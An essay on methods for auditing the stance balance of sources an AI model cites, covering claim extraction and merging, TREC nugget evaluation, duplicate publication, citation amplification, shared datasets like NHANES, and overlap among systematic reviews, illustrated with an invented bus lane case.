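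**Adding context.** "It" in the second sentence means the bus lane, and "its report" means the council's report. The paragraph doesn't say which bus Ruiz takes. Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the answer, and otherwise discards the whole sentence. Discarding it is a sensible precaution in fact-checking, but here it would delete the only opposing claim. An auditor should send such a sentence to a human reader instead. Claimify also puts inferred words in square brackets, which is worth copying because it shows the reader which words to verify.

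Missing context can be hard to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", which seems complete, but in the source Smith was speaking about electric vehicles, and he may oppose regulation elsewhere. To measure the problem, they searched for evidence on each claim and on a version that included as much context as possible. For about 81% of Claimify's claims, the missing context did no harm. For the rest, the shorter version led to a different verdict or to evidence that didn't support the fuller version. Three other extraction methods did slightly worse, at 78% to 79%.

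The second sentence contains two claims, one about journey times and one about punctuality. The auditor splits them because only one bears on the stated answer.

**Recording the speaker and the stance.** The finished list looks like this:

| Claim | Asserted by | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Street's bus lane opened in [May 2025]. | Newspaper | Not counted |
| Mill Street's bus lane cut average bus journeys by four minutes. | Council | Supports |
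| Mill Street's bus lane made bus services more punctual. | Council | Not counted |
| Mill Street's bus lane cut bus journeys in the morning rush hour by nine minutes. | Council's report | Supports |
| Dana Ruiz's evening bus [along Mill Street] is slower than before [the lane opened]. | Dana Ruiz | Opposes |

The speaker should go in a separate column from the claim. Otherwise, if one newspaper writes "The council said that journeys became shorter" and another writes "Journeys became shorter", a program that compares meanings would count the same claim twice, because the first sentence can be true even if journeys did not become shorter.

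Extraction from news will probably make most of its errors in attribution. One Copilot answer began "According to CNN", praised solar power and added that it could dominate the American grid within ten years. Claimify found no way to tell whether the forecast was CNN's or the writer's. The researchers' prompt for checking coverage also turned "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" into a plain statement about light. News articles quote people far more than Copilot's answers do, so there are more chances to omit who said something.

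Two of the five claims don't count towards the mix, because buses can run on time without being faster and the opening date is background. If the auditor labelled both as undecided, the mix for this paragraph would be 40:20:40 instead of 67:33:0, and an article could look balanced just because it had a lot of background. It makes sense to reserve the undecided label for claims that address the question and leave it open, such as "The data don't yet show whether journeys changed".

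Language models may also treat a document that doesn't support a claim as one that opposes it. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), Ai, Wu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 406 claims from molecular biology. When the model read one expert-chosen abstract per claim, its verdict matched the consensus in curated databases for 60.3% of the claims. With five abstracts from a search, the figure fell to 52.2%. In both conditions the model labeled too many claims as refuted, because it treated a lack of support as a refutation. These figures aren't error rates for reading stance, since some of the mismatch must come from abstracts that really do differ from the consensus. But an auditor who uses a model for this step should require it to point to the words that oppose the stated answer.

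The measured accuracy of the extraction itself is high. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated 99.0% of Claimify's claims as following from the source sentence and its context, against 89.1% for the weakest of the other three methods. The researchers labelled 80 claims themselves and disagreed with GPT-4o on five. Claimify also captured 87.6% of the checkable details in the sentences. The omissions would distort a stance mix only if they fell more heavily on one side, which the researchers had no reason to test.

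### Merging claims that mean the same

Other articles will make the council's claim in different words. Two claims are equivalent if neither could be true while the other was false. "The lane cut average bus journeys by four minutes" and "An average bus ride is four minutes shorter because of the lane" are equivalent. "The lane made bus journeys shorter" is not equivalent to either, because it follows from them but doesn't imply the figure. To keep the figure without counting much the same support twice, an auditor can file the specific claim under the general one and count the general one once.

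Having a language model check every pair of claims takes a lot of computation as the number of claims grows. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work with a method that an auditor can copy. An embedding model first selects the pairs with a similarity above 0.9. The language model then decides whether each of these pairs is a true paraphrase, and the program joins the confirmed pairs into clusters. These clusters can form chains, as clusters of copied articles do, so someone should read the least similar members of each cluster.

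Li and colleagues merge questions instead of statements. In their example, one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another gives it as 93 metres. Both answers go under a single question, each linked to its document. This format suits a disputed topic because a question such as "How did average bus journey times change?" can have both "four minutes shorter" and "no change" listed as answers.

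An auditor would have to leave out one step of Li and colleagues' procedure, though. After merging answers, they use a language model to remove any that look implausible or contradict the others. That is reasonable for making a clean answer key, but in an audit of one-sidedness, the contradicting answer may be what the assistant left out. The auditor should also count answers on each side separately, so that merging doesn't hide a disagreement.

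The choice of model matters too. Li and colleagues tried their procedure on reports by competing AI systems, ten of which used a method built on Meta's Llama models. Those ten received inflated scores when Llama also wrote the questions and answers for the evaluation, but not when Claude did. An auditor should therefore not extract claims with the same model that the audited assistant uses.

People have to check the extracted claims, and the result may depend on whether they or the software work first. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), experts mark a passage and note what matters in it before any AI is involved. One expert, reading about Mexico's avocado industry, noted "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". Software then helps match these notes to answers in small decisions that a second person can inspect. An audit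 could have experts annotate a sample of its documents in the same way, then compare their notes with the claims the software found.

### The nugget method

Researchers counted distinct pieces of information long before they had language models to extract them. In 2003, assessors at TREC listed the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer to a question should contain, then checked which of them each answer included. The Pyramid method, developed soon afterwards for judging summaries, groups phrases with the same meaning from several human-written summaries and gives more weight to content that appears in more of them. Key point analysis, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2020, is the closest of these methods to a stance audit. It matches many short arguments on a debate question to a few key points for and against, and reports how many arguments match each point.

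TREC revived the nugget method in 2024 for AI systems that search and then write an answer with citations. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which GPT-4o goes through the relevant documents and repeatedly updates a list of at most 30 nuggets, each up to twelve words long. It labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the 20 most important form the answer key. The model then grades each system's answer on whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

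An auditor can extract the nuggets from the reference corpus and treat the cited documents as the answers. This procedure measures coverage directly, but it wasn't designed to balance sides. A limit of 20 nuggets, sorted by importance, could exclude a minority argument, so it would be better to set a separate limit for each stance.

Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, did parts of the same work by hand. Writing the nuggets for one question took them about 2.5 hours, and correcting the model's draft took about one hour. To compare the results, Pradeep and colleagues ranked the competing systems under each procedure and calculated Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order is

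$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

When scores were averaged over all questions, the fully automatic scores and the scores based on human-corrected nuggets and human marking had a $\tau$ of 0.887, so they agreed on about 94% of pairs. On single questions, the average $\tau$ was 0.490, or agreement on about 75% of pairs. That average rose to 0.662 when people had corrected the nuggets and only the marking was automatic.

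This gap matters for citation audits because one audited question corresponds to a single TREC question. The figures suggest that an automatic claim list can give a fair picture of an assistant over dozens of questions, but that accusing it of bias on a particular question requires reading the claims first. People and the model disagreed mostly about partial matches, so a human should check those first. With corrected nuggets, the model chose "partial support" in 18.7% of cases and the assessors in 6.6%.

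A draft may also influence the assessors who correct it. The automatic ranking reached a $\tau$ of only 0.727 against nuggets that assessors had written from scratch. Part of the drop comes from having fewer questions, since the corrected nuggets gave 0.826 on a sample of the same size. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from assessors anchoring on the model's wording, which is a good reason to have experts take their notes before they see any draft.

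### Quotations and qualifiers

An article that quotes a critic without endorsing her is hard to label as a whole. In a list of claims, her statement is listed as opposing the stated answer, with her name in the speaker column. Counting only unattributed claims would leave nothing from the Mill Street paragraph, where the newspaper attributes all three relevant claims to someone else. Reporters routinely attribute claims this way, so the same rule would leave little to count in most news coverage.

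The exception is a claim that the article quotes in order to reject it. If the newspaper had added that timetable records show no change in evening journeys, the article would still contain Ruiz's claim but would also give readers a reason to doubt it. The auditor can record whether each document asserts, reports or rejects a claim, and calculate the mix with and without the rejected claims. If an article contains four supporting claims and two opposing ones, and rejects both opposing claims, its supporting share is 67% with the rejected claims included and 100% without them.

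Qualifiers can make similar claims distinct. "The vaccine prevented severe illness in people over 65" doesn't entail an average benefit in the whole population, or vice versa, so the auditor shouldn't merge the two claims. A claim's stance also depends on the stated answer. For example, a result for people over 65 doesn't settle whether healthy adults under 40 should have the vaccine.

A short summary of a document can lose a claim's qualifier, and extraction from the summary then can't recover it. Li and colleagues summarise each document before extracting claims because direct extraction gave them too many incidental details. For an audit of medical questions, it seems better to accept those details. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark compares long research reports written by AI systems, records each claim with its conditions and links both to the passage they came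 from. An auditor who does the same can check whether the conditions match before merging claims.

### How splitting moves the stance mix

The council might say that the lane made buses "faster, more frequent and more punctual". If the stated answer is "the lane improved the bus service", this could count as one supporting claim or three. Metropolitansky and Larson write that splitting claims into ever smaller ones "lacks a clear endpoint". They split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" by state, then show that the splitting could continue as far as "California exists".

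In practice the methods stop at very different points. From the same Copilot answers, one extracted 7,475 claims and another 29,036. A difference of that size makes raw totals meaningless, but it doesn't by itself change the stance mix. If a collection has $s$ supporting statements that split into $a$ claims each on average, and $o$ opposing statements that split into $b$ claims each, the supporting share is

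$$\frac{sa}{sa+ob}$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, they cancel out. The mix changes only when one side's statements split into more parts than the other's. That could easily happen if a council publishes a list of measured benefits and its opponents make one general complaint.

Suppose an assistant's cited set has four supporting statements and two opposing ones, while the reference corpus has ten of each. Every supporting statement can be split into three claims, but every opposing statement contains only one.

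| | Supporting share, cited set | Supporting share, corpus | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither split | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Both split | 86% | 75% | 11 points |
| Only the cited set split | 86% | 50% | 36 points |

The sources are the same in every row. Splitting both collections by the same rule prevents the worst error, but it doesn't restore the original gap.

One TREC question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the Atlantic trade in enslaved people. The assessors' corrected list had a general nugget, that the rulers sold slaves to European traders, and narrower ones about the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors. An assessor credited a sample answer with the general nugget and none of the narrower ones. On this point, the answer covers one nugget out of four if the list includes the narrower ones, and one out of one if it doesn't.

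Document length causes a related problem. Suppose the assistant cites a long council report with 40 supporting claims and 10 opposing ones, and a short page from a residents' group with two opposing claims. Many of the report's claims repeat one another, and merging the repeats leaves eight supporting claims and three opposing ones. One of the residents' claims matches one of those three.

| What the auditor counts | Supporting | Opposing | Supporting share |
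|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All claims | 40 | 12 | 77% |
| All claims, with equal total weight for each document | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Distinct claims after merging | 8 | 4 | 67% |

Counting all claims mostly measures how much the council wrote. Weighting each document equally removes the advantage of length, but each sentence on the residents' page then counts as much as 25 sentences of the report. Counting distinct claims seems the most defensible way to find out which arguments the reader can encounter, provided the auditor has a rule for when to stop splitting claims.

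The auditor can use a fixed list of sub-questions to decide when to stop splitting claims. For the bus lane, the list might contain average bus journeys, rush-hour journeys, evening journeys and car journeys. The auditor stops once each claim answers one sub-question, then counts each sub-question at most once per side, so the fifty-claim report gains nothing by repeating itself.

In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report scores on 22 long questions that the organisers had divided into subtopics. Assessors corrected the nuggets, assigned them to subtopics and marked the answers by hand. An answer covered a subtopic if it fully supported at least one of that subtopic's nuggets. The best system scored 0.39 by vital nugget and 0.70 by subtopic. The third-best of the 20 systems by nugget came ninth by subtopic, so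 the choice of unit changed the systems' ranking as well as their scores.

Subtopic scores hide detail, however, since one supported nugget out of six counts as much as six out of six. They also still require careful marking. When a language model replaced the assessors in marking the best system's answers, the system's score rose from 0.39 to 0.48 by nugget and from 0.70 to 0.76 by subtopic. An auditor should write the sub-questions before looking at the cited set, because otherwise it would be easy to base them on what the assistant found.

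### What merging hides

The main objection to counting distinct claims is that merging removes repetition whether or not the repetition carries information. Suppose ten documents say that the lane cut average bus journeys by four minutes, and one says that evening journeys became slower. After merging, there is one claim on each side. That is fair if the ten documents all repeat the council's press release, but it discards most of the evidence if ten teams timed the buses separately.

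Weighting each claim by the number of documents that contain it, in the spirit of the Pyramid method, would bring the repetition back without distinguishing these cases, and would again favour organisations that issue the most press releases. Frequency was also a poor guide to importance in tests by Li and colleagues, who picked 20 question-and-answer nuggets per topic in different ways and compared the resulting system rankings with those from human-written nuggets. Choosing the most frequent nuggets gave a $\tau$ of 0.541, a random choice 0.591, and a choice based on 19 quality criteria 0.734. The quality method had an advantage because it had learned its weights from human-written nuggets. The test covered only 16 topics, so the small difference between frequency and chance may be noise, but there is no sign that repetition across documents identified what people thought important.

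A better reply to the objection is to merge the claims but keep their links to the documents. Each distinct claim is then listed with every document that contains it, along with each document's copy cluster, speaker, passage and any conditions. The ten documents that credit the council would all have the same speaker listed. If they credited ten different research teams, the auditor would see that and could give the claim more weight in a separate calculation.

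ProClaim, a system Ai and colleagues built to check scientific claims, stores each extracted fact with its stance and a link to the paper it came from. Given the same papers, the system reached better verdicts from these stored facts than from the abstracts or full texts. That result concerns verdicts on narrow scientific claims, but it suggests that a list of claims with their sources can preserve the evidence an auditor needs.

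However, the links have to lead back to the underlying data. Ten papers by different authors may all have analysed the same bus company's records, and neither the wording of the claim nor the names of its speakers would show this.

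## Findings, studies and shared datasets

If ten papers rely on one bus company's records, a fault in those records affects all ten. To count the evidence on each side, an auditor therefore has to trace each claim to the data behind it and count findings rather than papers.

Two documents report the same finding if they answer the same question from the same data. The result determines the finding's stance. To be specific enough to compare, the question should name the population, the comparison and the outcome. "Did average bus journeys on Mill Street become shorter after the lane opened?" is one question, and whether evening journeys became shorter is another. A team that answers both from one set of timings has two findings.

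Medical researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question, have long made similar distinctions. PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for such reviews, defines records, reports and studies, and Wilding's library guide *Systematic reviews* quotes the definitions. The table adds datasets and findings, and applies all five terms to an invented university team that timed buses on Mill Street before and after the lane opened.

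| Term | Meaning | In the example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A database entry for a report | Two entries for the journal article, one for each of the other reports | 4 |
| Report | A document with information about a study | A conference abstract, a journal article and a later paper on evening buses | 3 |
| Study | An investigation with its own participants or observations | The team's timing of the buses | 1 |
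| Dataset | The observations in a form that people can analyse | The log of journey times | 1 |
| Finding | One result on one question from one body of data | Average journeys became shorter; evening journeys did not change | 2 |

A record only points to a source, so an auditor can delete duplicate records without losing anything. Studies and datasets usually match one to one, but not when other people reuse the data. A second team that reanalyses the same data has written a new report on the old study, though it will probably call its own work a study too.

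The number of findings in a study depends on how narrow the question is. López-López, Page and colleagues (2018), in *Dealing with effect size multiplicity in systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, discuss a review of cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety disorders. If every comparison, outcome and measurement scale counts as relevant, the review's 26 studies supply 115 results. A narrow question, such as whether individual therapy beats a placebo on one depression scale, leaves only two studies, with one result each.

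Results from the same participants are not statistically independent. López-López and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. Analysts can keep one result per study, or keep them all and model the dependence between them. An audit that only needs a stance mix can use the simpler method and count one finding per study for each question. It then needs a rule for choosing among several results, such as taking the outcome the researchers named as their main one. Choosing at random works only if the results are interchangeable, which López-López and colleagues call a strong assumption.

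### Linking reports to studies

Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, requires its reviewers to bring together multiple reports of the same study so that "each study rather than each report is ...". This is rule C42 in *Collecting data*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024). Reviewers may link the reports before or after extracting the data, since it sometimes becomes clear only during extraction that two reports describe one study.

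The chapter lists the most helpful features for linking reports. The right-hand column below gives their equivalents for the bus lane case, where there are no trial registrations.

| Feature of a medical study | Equivalent for a bus lane |
|---|---|
| Trial registration number | Name and version of the dataset |
| Authors' names | Authors' names |
| Sponsor and grant numbers | The body that commissioned the work |
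| Location and setting | Street and bus routes |
| Details of the treatment, such as dose | Length and operating hours of the lane |
| Number of participants and their condition at the start | Number of journeys timed and the average before the lane opened |
| Dates, length of follow-up and subgroups | Months and times of day covered |

No single feature reliably shows whether two reports describe the same study. Reports of one trial may have no author in common and may even differ on its design and results, so Li, Higgins and Deeks advise reviewers to compare as many features as possible and to write to the researchers if doubts remain. Two studies can also be mistaken for one. If a team repeats its own experiment at the same hospital a year later, the reports will share authors, sponsor, location and treatment, but the second experiment has new participants and is therefore a new study.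 Dates and participant numbers are most likely to reveal the difference.

Under rule C42, reviewers should also keep secondary reports, which may describe how the researchers chose participants or contain outcomes, especially harms, that the main article left out. In the Mill Street example, an auditor who kept only the journal article would lose the finding on evening buses, the one that doesn't support the stated answer. Corrections and retractions are also separate documents, and another mandatory Cochrane rule requires reviewers to check them. It therefore makes sense to keep every report in the audit file under its study and to note which report supplied the result.

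### What double counting does to a result

The best-known measurement of the damage from duplicate publication concerns ondansetron, a drug for nausea and vomiting. In *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) searched for every full report of a randomised trial of the drug in surgical patients. They found 84 reports, with 11,980 patients who had apparently received it. But nine trials accounted for 23 of the reports. Removing the 14 duplicates left 70 trials and 8,645 patients.

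The extra reports accounted for 17% of all reports and 28% of the patients in the inflated totals. A reader who counted every report as a separate trial would have exceeded the true number of trials by 20% and the true number of patients by 39%.

Duplication also changed how effective the drug appeared. Tramèr and colleagues compared a common dose with a placebo and calculated the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take the drug for one of them to avoid vomiting, so a lower number means a more effective drug.

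| Reports included | Number of reports | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Trials published once | 16 | 9.5 |
| Trials published repeatedly, original reports only | 3 | 3.9 |
| All original reports | 19 | 6.4 |
| All original reports and six duplicates | 25 | 4.9 |

Tramèr and colleagues express the overestimate as 23%, the change from 6.4 to 4.9. Measured by the number of patients spared, it is 31%, with about 16 in every 100 spared without the duplicates and about 20 with them. The duplicates added no patients, but they narrowed the 95% confidence interval from 5.3–7.9 to 4.4–5.6, which excludes the original estimate of 6.4.

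The duplicates created a systematic bias because the republished trials had better results than the rest. If the researchers had republished trials at random, the duplicates would have created only false precision. The three republished trials are 16% of the 19 trials but account for nine of the 25 reports, or 36%. An auditor who calculates a stance mix by counting reports would likewise overstate the supporting side in any collection where positive results are more likely to be republished.

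The duplicates were hard to recognise. Four pairs of reports on the same trial had no author in common. Some duplicates gave different patient numbers or characteristics from the original, others mixed old data with new, and one trial appeared in two languages. Only one of the 23 reports clearly mentioned another publication of the same data, in a footnote about a forthcoming paper. The researchers confirmed most cases by writing to authors or to the manufacturer. For two trials the authors never replied, so the researchers relied on identical outcome data. Copy detection would have been little use against a translation, and matching by author would have missed the four pairs with no shared author.

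These figures come from one drug, and the team started looking because it had already found a trial published three times. The manufacturer also appears to have sponsored all nine repeated trials. The share of duplicates is probably lower in most fields. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found only six instances among 1,194 articles that Korean meta-analyses had included. Meta-analysts try to remove duplicates before they start, though, so that rate covers only the duplicates they missed. Including the duplicates raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14 in one affected meta-analysis and didn't change it in another.

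The results of one trial can also be published in pieces. Huston and Moher (1996), in *How many redundant publications does it take to screw in a light bulb?*, traced the publications on two trials of risperidone, a drug for schizophrenia, each run at several hospitals. They found over a dozen reports, often with different authors and no reference to the larger trial. Some researchers had published the results from their own hospital before the full results came out, which Huston and Moher call disaggregation. *Publication bias and the integrity of psychiatry research* cites a more extreme case, a trial of the related drug olanzapine that appeared in some form in 83 publications.

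Publishing a trial's results in parts makes the findings look more consistent than they are. If a trial ran at five hospitals and each hospital also publishes its own results, the full report will tend to agree with the five smaller ones because it combines their data. These reports list different locations and sample sizes, so an auditor has to check whether the smaller study's hospital and dates fall within the larger trial's. If they do, the larger trial already includes its patients, and the smaller study shouldn't be counted again on the same question.

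### Papers that repeat a result

Most documents that state a result have no data of their own. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced citations of the claim that muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce the protein β amyloid and are damaged by it. At least 200 medical journal articles had presented this as likely or established fact.

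Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim or closely related molecules, with 675 citations between them. Ten mattered most because they had data on the question. Four of these, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, while a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supporting ones.

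The share of sources that support the claim depends almost entirely on what is counted. Of the 675 citations, 636 (94%) supported the claim, but only four of the ten papers with data (40%) did. Greenberg adds that two of those four probably reported mostly the same data, and merging them leaves three supporting papers out of nine. Even that count is rough, because the opposing papers didn't all address the same question. Some tested whether the protein was present at all, and others whether it was specific to this disease or also appeared in other damaged muscle. A strict count of findings would count those questions separately.

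Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean the growth of a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. Of the chains of citations linking one paper to another, 95% passed through four reviews by one research group. A reader who followed the references in a recent article would probably have found those reviews and then the supporting data, without learning that the other six papers existed.

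Amplification also happens outside medicine. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) examined the claims that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the freshwater people withdraw. They gathered 3,693 documents that state these figures or are cited for them. Only about 1.5% of the cited documents provided original data. For the crop figure, 40% of citation paths ended in a document that doesn't contain the number, and another 40% ended in one that states it without data or a source. For the water figure, the two shares were 30% each.

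A poorly sourced number can still be correct. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the water figure from the available data and models, 95% of their results fell between 70% and 85%, so the familiar 70% is possible but at the low end. The crop figure did worse, since four-fifths of the results for wheat and maize were below 40%. A reader could not have told from the three thousand repetitions which number would hold up better.

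To count findings, an auditor has to trace each claim to a document that explains how somebody collected or calculated the result. News articles often name the researchers or link to them, which makes this fairly quick. The auditor also has to read the original, because papers that cite it can misstate what it found. Greenberg describes a paper that found no trace of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation.

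Some documents can't be traced back to any data. They still belong in a count of documents or claims, but they add no finding, and the audit should report how many there were on each side. A council that announces a four-minute saving without publishing its timings is a harder case. It probably timed its buses, so it seems fair to record one finding and note that nobody can check it. Leaving such cases out would favour whichever side has the budget to publish full reports.

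### Many papers on one dataset

Public datasets let many teams publish on the same participants without copying one another. For example, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits around 10,000 new people every two years for an examination and questions about their health and diet. The survey that ended in 2023 included over 700 variables, and anyone can download the data.

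Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that link a single factor to a single health condition and found 341 from 2014 to 2024. There were about four a year up to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by early October 2024. Ready-made software can now fetch and analyse the data, and the researchers suspect that paper mills, companies that sell authorship, use this software together with AI. They don't accuse any particular paper. Their search was narrow, so the real number of such papers may be much higher.

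Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Nearly all of them name different factors, so their findings are distinct. Low vitamin C intake and poor dental health, for example, are separate possible causes, and one could matter without the other. But the findings all come from the same survey, NHANES. If the people who joined it in some year happened to include unusually many who were both depressed and in poor physical health, then inactivity, a large waist and a bad diet would all appear more closely tied to depression than they are. The papers also share the survey's measurements and design. NHANES questions each person only once, so none of these papers could show whether inactivity leads to depression or the reverse, even with a larger sample.

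How much this matters depends on the audited question. For "Is vitamin C intake linked to depression?", only one of the 28 papers is relevant. For "Does a poor diet go with depression?", at least four are relevant, on vitamin C, the Mediterranean diet, anthocyanidins (a group of plant pigments) and an index of inflammatory foods. Because these four findings come from one survey, they should together carry less weight than four findings from four surveys.

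Some of the 28 findings are barely distinct. One paper tested non-HDL cholesterol, and another tested the ratio of non-HDL to HDL cholesterol, so a person with an unusual value on one will tend to have an unusual value on the other. Two papers tested physical activity. An auditor can merge papers on the same factor if they cover the same years, and should at least note which factors overlap.

Separate publication also hides how many tests researchers ran. With a threshold of $p < 0.05$, about one in twenty tests of factors with no real link will appear significant by chance. A single team testing 28 factors would correct for that, but 28 teams testing one each do not. Suchak and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for tests that depend on one another. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts the one in position $i$ roughly as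 follows:

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = p_i \times \frac{m}{i}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With 28 tests, the adjustment multiplies each p-value by about 110 and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. The link with inflammatory bowel disease, ranked 13th with $p = 0.002$, has an adjusted p-value of 0.017 and remains significant. The link with muscle mass, ranked 15th with $p = 0.008$, has an adjusted p-value of 0.059 and is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after the adjustment.

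That number isn't exact, because nobody knows how many other factors researchers tested but never published. A paper whose result loses significance also doesn't become evidence against its own claim. An audit should move the 15 links that failed the correction no further than undecided, in both the cited set and the reference corpus.

Two papers that use NHANES may also draw on different people, since each survey recruits new participants. Suchak and colleagues looked at 14 papers on an inflammation score calculated from blood cell counts and found that only four used all the available years. Two of the 14 linked the score to diabetes. One used the surveys from 2003 to 2018 and the other used those from 2017 to 2020, so they share only the 2017–18 survey. Because most of their participants differ, they should be treated as two findings, though they should be treated as one if the periods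 were nearly the same. The auditor should record the survey years as well as the dataset's name, which doesn't show how many participants two papers share.

Many papers repeat the same question. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for NHANES papers from 2021 to mid-2025 that tested the same factor against the same condition. They found 411 papers on only 156 pairs of factor and condition. Six papers on the link between chronic kidney disease and a score for diet and lifestyle appeared within one year. Counting each pair once reduces the total by 62%. This figure somewhat overstates the repetition, because the researchers treated papers as redundant even when one covered men and the other women, or when the survey years differed. Some of the same researchers also produced the count of 341 papers, and the team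 took part of its list of factors from that work, so the two results don't independently confirm each other.

As with rewritten news articles, text matching is unlikely to catch this kind of repetition. Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite published NHANES papers into three new manuscripts with altered numbers, which took about two hours each. A leading plagiarism checker matched no more than 5% of any manuscript to a single source, the level at which the researchers would have expected an editor to look more closely. The experiment shows that such rewriting is possible, but it doesn't show that the 411 papers were produced that way. The researchers found redundant papers by searching titles for the names of factors and conditions, then reading the titles and abstracts. An auditor can use the same method to compare papers by dataset, years, factor and outcome.

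Other public datasets have similar problems. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises concerns about papers on UK Biobank, a large British health database, and questions the originality of papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study. An extract, such as a table of one country's figures, repeats an existing finding, while a paper that uses the same figures to answer a new question reports a new finding from a shared dataset.

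### When analyses of one dataset disagree

Research on vitamin D and depression presents a further difficulty. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers reporting that people with low vitamin D were more often depressed. A fourth NHANES paper found that the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. The ratio in favour of a link is 75:25 when counted by paper, and 30 to 2, or about 94:6, when counted by Google Scholar citations. But all four papers draw on the same survey, and its data seem to support both conclusions.

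One reason for the apparent conflict may be that the papers address different questions. In this survey, people with little vitamin D may well be depressed more often, even if the vitamin plays no part and a poor diet causes both. The three papers would then be right that low vitamin D and depression are associated, and the fourth would be right that diet explains the association. If the audited question is whether vitamin D matters independently of diet, only an analysis that accounts for diet can answer it.

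Findings sometimes conflict even when the question is the same. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The teams had made different but mostly defensible choices, such as which other characteristics of players and referees to take into account.

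The 29 results come from one dataset, so they should share a total weight of one, divided into 0.69 supporting and 0.31 undecided in proportion to the results. Labelling the whole dataset as supporting because most teams said so would hide the disagreement. The nine teams that found no significant effect count as undecided because failing to find an effect is different from showing that there is none.

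That division is fair only because the organisers recruited the teams in advance and reported every result, which isn't true of published papers. For vitamin D, dividing the weight equally among papers would give the supporting side 0.75 because three teams published the simpler analysis, and a paper mill could raise that to 0.9 by publishing six more. For ordinary publications, the auditor should choose between analyses using a criterion fixed beforehand, such as whether they adjust for the obvious alternative explanations. If no such criterion separates them, the finding is undecided, however many papers are on each side.

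The auditor can also calculate how much the decision matters. Suppose a cited set has two supporting findings, one opposing finding and one on which the analyses conflict. The supporting share is 75% if the disputed finding is counted as supporting and 50% if it is counted as opposing. If the supporting share in the reference corpus is 50%, the stance gap is between zero and 25 points, and the auditor can't tell whether the assistant was one-sided without first settling what the disputed dataset shows.

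### Reviews that include the same studies

AI assistants may cite systematic reviews instead of single studies, and reviews on one question tend to include many of the same studies. Three reviews that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one. The usual measure of this is the corrected covered area, which Pieper and colleagues proposed in 2014. It starts from a table with a row for each study and a column for each review, and a mark wherever a review includes a study. With $N$ marks, $r$ distinct studies and $c$ reviews, it is

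$$\text{CCA} = \frac{N - r}{rc - r}$$

Every study must appear in at least one review, so $r$ of the marks don't indicate overlap. The numerator counts the remaining marks, and the denominator is the maximum possible number of them. The result is 0 if no study appears in more than one review and 1 if every review includes every study. For two reviews, it equals the Jaccard similarity of their lists of studies.

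Suppose three reviews of bus lanes include 12 studies each, which makes 36 inclusions, and there are 20 distinct studies among them. Then

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{36 - 20}{20 \times 3 - 20} = \frac{16}{40} = 40\%$$

Pieper and colleagues call an overlap of up to 5% slight, 6–10% moderate, 11–15% high and anything above 15% very high. On that scale, 40% is far above the threshold for very high overlap. The thresholds are conventions, and no calculation shows that evidence becomes unreliable at 15%.

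The same 40% can look very different study by study. Suppose eight studies appear in all three reviews and twelve others appear in one review each, which gives 24 + 12 = 36 inclusions. All eight shared studies found that bus lanes shorten journeys. Of the four studies unique to each review, one supports that finding and three oppose it. Each review then contains nine supporting studies and three opposing ones, so all three will probably conclude that bus lanes shorten journeys. The supporting share is 100% counted by review, 75% (27 of 36) counted by inclusion, and 55% (11 of 20) counted by study.

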